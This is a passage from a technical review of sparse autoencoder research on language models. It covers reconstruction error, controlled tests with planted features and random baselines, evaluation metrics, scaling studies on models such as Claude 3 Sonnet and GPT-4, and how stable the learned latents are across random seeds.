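Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ is predictable rather than random noise. They studied autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 247,000 hidden states. A linear function of the hidden state explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. A linear map explained 15% to 72% of the error vector itself, often about half. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

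The predictable part may consist of sparse features that the dictionary has not learned yet, in which case a larger dictionary should remove it. Or it may lie in dimensions that are active on nearly every token, which a sparsity penalty discourages the autoencoder from representing. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which supports the first explanation. But when the researchers extrapolated the trend, some of it remained even for very large dictionaries. They suggest giving autoencoders a small extra component that is always active. If such a component proved necessary, it would count against the claim that everything in a hidden state is sparse, though the rest of the hidden state could still be sparse.

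By contrast, the part of the error that no linear map predicts stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew with L0 fixed. A new autoencoder trained on this part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Yet adding either part back into the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the model depends on both. The researchers conclude that the unpredictable part probably does not consist of ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture.

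The part of the error that a linear map cannot predict need not come from nonlinear features in the model. The hidden state $x$ is a linear function of itself, so whatever a linear map cannot predict in $x - \hat{x}$ must come from $\hat{x}$, the autoencoder's own output. Engels and colleagues give a similar warning about their finding that the reconstruction predicts half of this error. When they replaced the encoder with a search for the latents' strengths on each hidden state, keeping the same number of active latents, the unpredictable part barely changed. Allowing more latents to be active did reduce it, which suggests that limiting their number to keep the description very sparse causes at least part of it. The evidence against linearity is weaker, and one of their checks favours linearity. A linear function of the full hidden state predicted its squared length almost perfectly, as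 they would expect if the hidden state were a sum of many nearly perpendicular features.

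## Controlled tests: planted features and random baselines

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures, such as explained variance, interpretability scores, and how well single latents pick out a known concept. A good score is evidence of success only if a failed autoencoder would score badly. To test this, researchers either plant features in artificial hidden states and look for them in the trained dictionary, or make part of the system random and see whether the scores fall. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did both in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

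### Looking for 3,200 planted features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial hidden state was a weighted sum of about 20 of these directions, with weights scattered around 1. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested Matryoshka autoencoders, with settings that matched the data: 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent's direction with an overlap above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In a second version, feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of inputs to three in a million, closer to the long tail of rare features expected in text. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other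 types 7–9%, but all four explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not show which dictionary had recovered more features.

These percentages weight rare and common features equally, and the autoencoders recovered almost only the most frequent ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. The failure therefore matters less to someone looking for a model's everyday topics than to someone looking for a rare concept such as deception.

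TopK found the features when they were equally frequent, so the data contained the information needed to find them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on the number of active latents for each input makes training less likely to settle on a different dictionary. They don't recommend TopK because of this result, since it had no such advantage on a real language model, and they think it succeeded here because the artificial data is simple.

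A larger test gave more encouraging results. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Many of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when its parent is, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" are never active together. The autoencoders had 4,096 latents, because the researchers expect dictionaries for real models to also have fewer latents than there are features. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features that its latents matched best. Probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

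The two tests differ in how crowded the space is. By the formula $\sqrt{k/d}$, reading one feature along its direction picks up noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$$

in the smaller test, relative to the strength of the feature, but only $\sqrt{34/768} \approx 0.21$ in the larger one. For comparison, 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would give 0.26. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since theirs leaves out correlations between features. It would be harder in that respect, but it might also be less crowded.

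Neither test settles which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on the larger test, where TopK matched the planted features best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among the types they tried, which did not include TopK. The two groups measured recovery differently, and training details may also matter.

Both groups found that an autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states better yet recover the planted features less well. In the larger test, autoencoders that used matching pursuit, which picks directions one at a time, explained the most variance but matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, these autoencoders explained even more variance and recovered the features less well. A flexible encoder can apparently build a hidden state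 from directions that happen to overlap with it, even if they don't match the planted features.

Planted features are linear and sparse by construction, so these failures cannot come from a model storing concepts in some other way. The experiment shows that autoencoders would have trouble even if the linear representation hypothesis were true, but it does not test whether the hypothesis is true of language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore go too far in concluding that the bottleneck is in the autoencoders and their training, not in the hypothesis. They acknowledge that they had to guess how many features to plant, how strongly to correlate them and how much they should overlap.

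### What a wrong L0 does to the latents

The correct number of active latents was known in the smaller test because the features were planted. With a real model, researchers have to choose that number, and they usually treat the choice as a trade-off between a simple description and an accurate one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that a wrong choice also changes what the latents represent.

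One experiment used five perpendicular planted features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with a matching L0 of 2 recovered all five perfectly. When another autoencoder started at the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, its latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a component of feature 0. This component was negative in a version of the experiment where feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present.

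Suppose "Christmas" and "December" have perpendicular directions, both with strength 1. Half of the texts that mention Christmas also mention December, and other texts rarely mention December. The autoencoder can use only one latent per text. If the latent for "Christmas" points exactly along the "Christmas" direction, the squared error is 0 when Christmas occurs alone and 1 when both occur, for an average of 0.5. If the latent tilts towards "December", along (0.85, 0.53), the errors are 0.28 and 0.11, for an average of 0.19. Training to reduce this error will therefore tilt the latent, even though it then no longer stands for one concept.

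The same happened with 50 planted features in 100 dimensions, where 11 of the features were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one.

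An L0 that is too high also does harm, but less than one that is too low. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. An autoencoder that started with an L0 of 20 and moved to 11 during training still found the features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

To estimate the right L0 for a real model, they measured how much latents overlap, because latents that share unwanted components overlap more. In the test with 50 features, the average size of the overlap was smallest when L0 was 11. On Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 latents, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On more than 100 tasks that involve picking out a known concept, the autoencoders also did best at an L0 of about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

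If 200 is roughly right, a token has more active features than most published dictionaries allow, though still under 1% of the latents. But the evidence for that number is weaker than the evidence that a low L0 does damage. The overlap was almost flat over a wide range on one layer of Gemma, and the researchers say the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed active too often and others not often enough, so there may be no single correct value for a whole dictionary.

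### Autoencoders with frozen parts

In the other half of their study, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps its random starting direction, and training can change only the rest of the autoencoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (The cosine similarity of two directions is their overlap when both have length 1.)
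- In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, while the thresholds and the latents' directions are trainable.

The evaluation used three tests besides explained variance. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents and then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it, where guessing would be right half the time. The probing test measured how accurately a concept, such as a profession or a language, could be identified from the single latent most associated with it. The causal editing test checked whether replacing some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" made the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

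Their summary figures are strikingly close: 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained autoencoders on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But these figures do not all come from the same baseline. The 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one. The results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160 were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
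|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. Across three layers of two models, full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

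### How much a soft-frozen latent can learn

Korznikov and colleagues rely most on the soft-frozen decoder in their argument, because it comes closest to full training on interpretability and causal editing. They calculate that the probability of a given concept having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the decoder cannot have learned meaningful directions and must be using random ones efficiently.

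The calculation rules out an exact match with a concept, but not a partial one. Let $r$ be the starting direction of a latent and $c$ the direction of a concept, perpendicular to $r$. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with $r$, so it satisfies the constraint. Its cosine with the concept is 0.6. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$ with the concept, so training can make the match about thirty times as strong. Picking the best of the 73,728 starting directions raises the possible cosine to about 0.67.

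Tighter constraints show how much this freedom matters:

| Lowest cosine allowed with the starting direction | Possible cosine with a perpendicular concept | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

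The last row uses directions drawn uniformly at random, as the soft-frozen decoder does. The frozen decoder in the previous table drew its directions to vary in the same way as real hidden states, which gives it an advantage. Korznikov and colleagues stress that probing and editing scores hardly change between 0.80 and 0.95. But between 0.95 and a complete freeze, explained variance drops from 0.69 to 0.43 and causal editing from 0.68 to 0.56. Small movements of the directions therefore contribute a good deal, so the soft-frozen decoder is better described as partly trained than as random.

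Probing and interpretability scores don't follow this pattern, because they depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder is free to learn, so their good scores on these two tests do not come from random latents.

### A fully random autoencoder

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this separation directly on a Gemma Scope autoencoder. One altered version kept the encoder but shuffled the latents' directions, so each latent had another's direction. A second had random weights everywhere and a threshold that kept L0 the same.

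| Test | Trained | Shuffled directions | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or interpretability but ruined causal editing. When everything was random, all three scores fell clearly. Standard tests can therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from one that has learned nothing, which answers part of the challenge from frozen baselines. In those baselines, Korznikov and colleagues froze one half of the autoencoder, and the other half could still adapt to it.

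The results still cast doubt on the metrics, because a random autoencoder reaches a respectable probing accuracy of 0.74 and interpretability score of 0.69. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will be associated with almost any concept by chance. Small differences between scores are even weaker evidence. Chanin reran the tests on one autoencoder with different random seeds and found that a difference below 0.035 between single runs of one-latent probing could be noise. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although Korznikov's team averaged three runs, which reduces noise. With five latents the test is less noisy, and the trained autoencoder leads the frozen decoder by 0.05.

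Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the planted features of SynthSAEBench and scored it on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing the latents for one concept stops a classifier from relying on that concept. Eleven of 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. Probing was a better test, because its scores mostly rose with the true quality of the dictionary. But probes using 16 latents identified single planted features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

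The frozen baselines support the conclusion that much of what people can do with a dictionary does not require its directions to match the model's features exactly. This matters for anyone who treats a latent's direction as the model's own representation of a concept, but it does not show that trained latents are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap between them and the new design on each metric.

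### Transformers with random weights

A different control randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They also used the models before any training.

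As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if that token had appeared before. They trained TopK autoencoders with an L0 of 32 on all these versions. Llama-3.1-70B then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and, for each one, judged whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated it.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while scores for random inputs were close to chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and random weights.

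The latents themselves differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it stayed low. Many of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens, as in the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues, and so revealed little beyond which token the model had just read.

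These latents are not inventions of the autoencoder, because a random model still passes on information about its input. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a sum of new directions with exactly the same strengths. The sparsity survives although the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to describe sparsely, so random layers may even add to the effect. They leave open which explanation matters more for their main result.

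A sparse, readable description of a hidden state may reflect the sparsity of the text rather than a way of storing concepts that the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues, however, discuss earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the input.

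According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results as valid but thought the automated scoring of descriptions partly explained them. This fits the finding about single-token latents, since a score that rewards easy descriptions will favour such latents. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend routinely using random models as a baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are.

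### Knockoff copies of latents

Average scores do not show which individual latents to trust. A researcher who checks thousands of latents for a link with positive or negative sentiment will find many that seem related by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates an artificial counterpart for each latent. The counterparts have the same correlations with one another as the real latents do, but the method creates them without using the sentiment labels. Any apparent link between a counterpart and sentiment, beyond what it shares with the real latents, is therefore due to chance.

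Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and recorded their strengths on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A classifier then predicted sentiment from the 512 latents and their 512 rivals together. If it gives latent $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its rival the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the latent's score is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A latent unrelated to sentiment is as likely to lose to its rival as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by a given margin therefore estimates how many beat their rivals by that margin only by chance. The method sets the margin so that, on average, at most 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries. It selected 129 latents, so about 13 of them may be spurious.

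Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the claim about the 75% does not follow. A latent for French text or legal terms could be accurate and important to the model without helping to classify film reviews. The method can also miss a latent that does track sentiment if other latents provide the same information, and failing a strict threshold does not prove that a latent is irrelevant.

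The 10% guarantee also depends on realistic knockoffs. They are drawn from a bell-curve model of the latents' strengths, but real latents are zero on many inputs and never negative. The experiment covers one layer of one small model with a single random seed. Within those limits, knockoffs are a reasonable way to choose latents for a particular task, but they require labels for that task, so they cannot validate a dictionary of concepts nobody has thought of yet.

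## Scaling studies: whether more compute finds more concepts

The third argument for sparse autoencoders is that they scale. It has five steps:

1. Running a language model on ordinary text produces as many hidden states to train on as anyone can afford.
2. Nobody has to define a concept or label examples of it, so a dictionary of a million latents takes no more labelling than one of a thousand.
3. The encoder turns a hidden state into latent strengths in a single pass, whereas classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every vector.
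4. The training loss falls predictably as the computing budget grows, so researchers can plan a large run from small ones.
5. Language models can name the latents, so people don't have to read through millions of them.

The conclusion that using more compute will uncover more of a model's concepts also depends on the assumption that a dictionary with more latents and a lower loss contains more of those concepts.

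The costs in the first three steps are easy to estimate. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the encoder and decoder matrices together have 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the adjustments. For the 8 billion tokens that Bricken and colleagues used, the total is

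$$6 \times (1.07 \times 10^9) \times (8 \times 10^9) \approx 5 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A graphics processor that sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about two days. Producing the hidden states can cost more than this. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ in total. Stopping at the middle layer halves that, and one run can supply several autoencoders.

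### What a one-pass encoder loses

Bricken and colleagues chose the one-pass encoder over classical solvers because it is fast and because they wanted a weak encoder. They also found that more training data made the latents easier to interpret, which is a reason to prefer a fast encoder to a precise one.

This loss of precision is called the amortisation gap, the difference between the encoder's description of a hidden state and the best sparse description available. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find the best description every time. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that a standard encoder is not flexible enough if there are more features than dimensions and any two or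 more features can be active together. Before the cut-off, the encoder's values are a linear function of the hidden state, so they can vary in only as many independent ways as the hidden state has dimensions. That is too few to reproduce every combination of feature strengths.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap between classical sparse coding and a sparse autoencoder using 16 planted features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. Sparse coding recovered the true strengths of the features more than 10% better than the autoencoder did, and their true directions about 10% better. An encoder with an extra hidden layer also recovered the directions better than the autoencoder did, but the strengths only slightly better. The gap was wider in a test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

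They then trained three kinds of encoder on GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. GPT-4o named the latents and predicted their activity from the names. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and an iterative solver. The researchers had not tuned the solver for data of this size. The encoder with a hidden layer has about 149 million weights, against 13 million for the standard one, but it still needs only one pass.

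O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers need not keep the encoder weak. They argue that a hidden state results from many rounds of computation, so there is no reason to limit the encoder to the power of one layer. This is a fair reply to the claim that an encoder should resemble an MLP layer. But a stronger encoder might still find structure the language model cannot access, and their interpretability score would not reveal this because it measures whether people can describe a latent, not whether the language model uses it.

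### Thirty-four million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet

The first sparse autoencoders for language models were trained on models far smaller than commercial ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They used smaller runs to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between more latents and more training steps. With the best division, the loss fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same factor. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

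In all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. But many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

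Increasing the dictionary size 32-fold produced only about 11 times as many live latents. Some of the dead latents may be rare rather than useless, since a latent that activates once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

Some of the live latents were more abstract than anything in the earlier small models. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. One responded to the names of computer functions that add numbers, including a function that adds only by calling another function. When the researchers fixed this latent at five times its highest observed strength, the model gave 3, the sum of 1 and 2, as the output of a function that multiplies them. For 82% of the latents sampled from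 the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so most of these latents were not copies of neurons.

### How rare a concept can be

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. To search for a concept's latent, they gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then described each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to that concept.

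They repeated the search for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Concepts that were common in the training text usually had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

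Frequency matters because a latent for a common concept lowers the loss on more tokens. Training therefore fills the dictionary roughly in order of frequency, and more live latents let it include rarer concepts. In many collections, the millionth most common item is about a tenth as frequent as the hundred-thousandth, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is why the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of live latents.

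Training compute rises faster than the number of latents. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of tokens, so finding concepts ten times as rare would take a hundred times as much compute. By this rule, going from the 131,072 latents in the earlier example to a billion would multiply the compute by about 58 million.

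This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's concepts. The missing concepts are the rarest, as in Korznikov and colleagues' tests with planted features. The reconstruction may still contain information about them. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for New York City would not find a latent for it.

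Training the autoencoder on text that mentions the rare concepts more often may be a remedy that needs less compute. It is unclear whether this would work. Anthropic trained its autoencoders on much the same mixture of text as the language model, so the experiment cannot show whether the autoencoder or the language model has to see a concept often. Researchers would also have to think of the concepts beforehand, which gives up part of the advantage over labelled probes.

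### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

OpenAI researchers later trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's hidden states. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that only 7% of the latents were dead. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary had. The researchers kept most latents alive by starting each latent's encoder weights equal to its direction and adding the extra loss term for dead latents. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died, so dead latents seem to be a problem of training technique rather than a limit of the method.

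The loss again followed a smooth law, but with a floor. For 32 active latents, the fitted formula for a dictionary of $n$ latents gives an error, as a share of the variance, of about

$$0.20 + 1.5\,n^{-0.16}$$

The error is about 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11% of the second term and none of the first, which sets a floor on the error. Possible explanations for the floor include noise in the hidden states or structure that sparse directions represent poorly, as in Engels and colleagues' study of reconstruction errors. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Smooth scaling also occurs outside language models' internal layers. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fitted power laws with exponents of 0.12 and 0.13 to autoencoders trained on vectors that summarise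 scientific abstracts.

Lower reconstruction error is weak evidence of better latents when the dictionaries differ in size. Picking one latent out of 16 million takes 24 bits, against 17 bits for one out of 131,072, so the same number of active latents can describe a hidden state more precisely even if none of them matches a concept. A dictionary with one latent for every possible hidden state would reconstruct each state perfectly without explaining any of them. The OpenAI team therefore also searched for the best single latent for each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. Larger dictionaries generally did better, although they also offer more chances of an accidental fit.

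Even an autoencoder with 16 million latents missed much of the information GPT-4 uses. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's hidden states, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered, a more lenient measure.

Few groups can afford such runs, so most researchers use autoencoders that others have published. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers the layers of the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family. Llama Scope does the same for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. These collections give the scalability argument practical support, because other researchers can search the results without paying for the training.

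### Comparing small dictionaries with large ones

Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries replaced some latents with more specific ones and added others. The dictionary with one million latents had one for San Francisco, the four-million dictionary had two more specific ones in its place, and the largest had eleven. This kind of splitting follows from the training loss and need not add a new concept. But the two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

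*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) moved latents between autoencoders to separate those that add new information from those that repeat it. The study used eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. A latent in a larger autoencoder counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent direction in the smaller one was below 0.7. The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the 768-latent one, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding novel latents to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information that it had missed. Adding the other latents tended to make the reconstructions worse because they duplicated information already there, so they could only replace existing latents.

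Leask and colleagues tested whether latents in large dictionaries are basic units by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It reconstructed each of 49,152 directions from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein was split into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder with a dictionary of 3,072.

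Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. The evidence that small dictionaries miss information is strong. The evidence that latents can be divided further is weaker, because the meta-latents explain only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The remaining 45% could include a component specific to Einstein. Absorption would also make latents divisible. If a latent for dogs has absorbed the "animal" direction, it will split into "animal" and something specific to dogs, even if the language model has a separate feature for each.

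### Changing the data and the random seed

The loss, which a planned scaling run uses to judge when training is sufficient, settles long before the latents do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstructions with 50 million tokens were nearly as good as with 500 million, and more data did not consistently improve absorption or interpretability scores. Yet in a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched one in the 500-million-token version when trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% did when trained on 50 million.

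Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents will eventually match if more data brings training closer to the lowest possible loss and only one dictionary achieves that loss. Researchers can test these conditions in practice by training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. If training always ends at the same dictionary, changing the seed should make no difference.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in identical order, changing only the seed. They paired each latent with one in the other dictionary to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. The two dictionaries shared 30% of their latents for Llama 3 8B,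 with 131,072 latents each, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 each. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in no other run.

Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Many of the latents that appeared in only one run still had accurate descriptions, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another would find. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the hidden states, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. Google DeepMind also told them that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Latents that recur within that collection may therefore match partly because the autoencoders shared a seed.

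Seed-specific latents may matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a 75% chance of a close match in another run, and most latents recurred either nearly always or almost never. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model and the dictionary are smaller, and perhaps because only the directions had to match.

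The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the unstable groups were four times as large to allow for their lower activity. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and used those that recurred most to initialize new autoencoders. After brief further training, the new autoencoders explained about as much variance as ordinary ones and were more stable, so combining several runs can produce a more reproducible dictionary.

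As a group, unstable latents cover much the same part of the space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Suppose a concept varies within a plane, and one run covers the plane with three latents at 120° to one another. Another run might learn the same arrangement turned by 60°. The closest pairs then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent has a match, although both runs have found the same plane. Disagreement between seeds is expected if some concepts need more than one dimension, and it gives no reason to doubt that the model represents them.

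### Curves that use up latents

Concepts that vary continuously could also slow the discovery of new ones by taking up extra latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as a problem of dividing latents among features, with each new latent going wherever it lowers the total loss most. A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, and a second does not help. But a feature whose values form a circle can use dozens, because each latent can then cover a shorter arc and fewer need to be active at once.

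In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss that remains on a manifold (a curve or surface) with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping a little for a long time. If every feature is a manifold and $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of features found by $N$ latents grows only as

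$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

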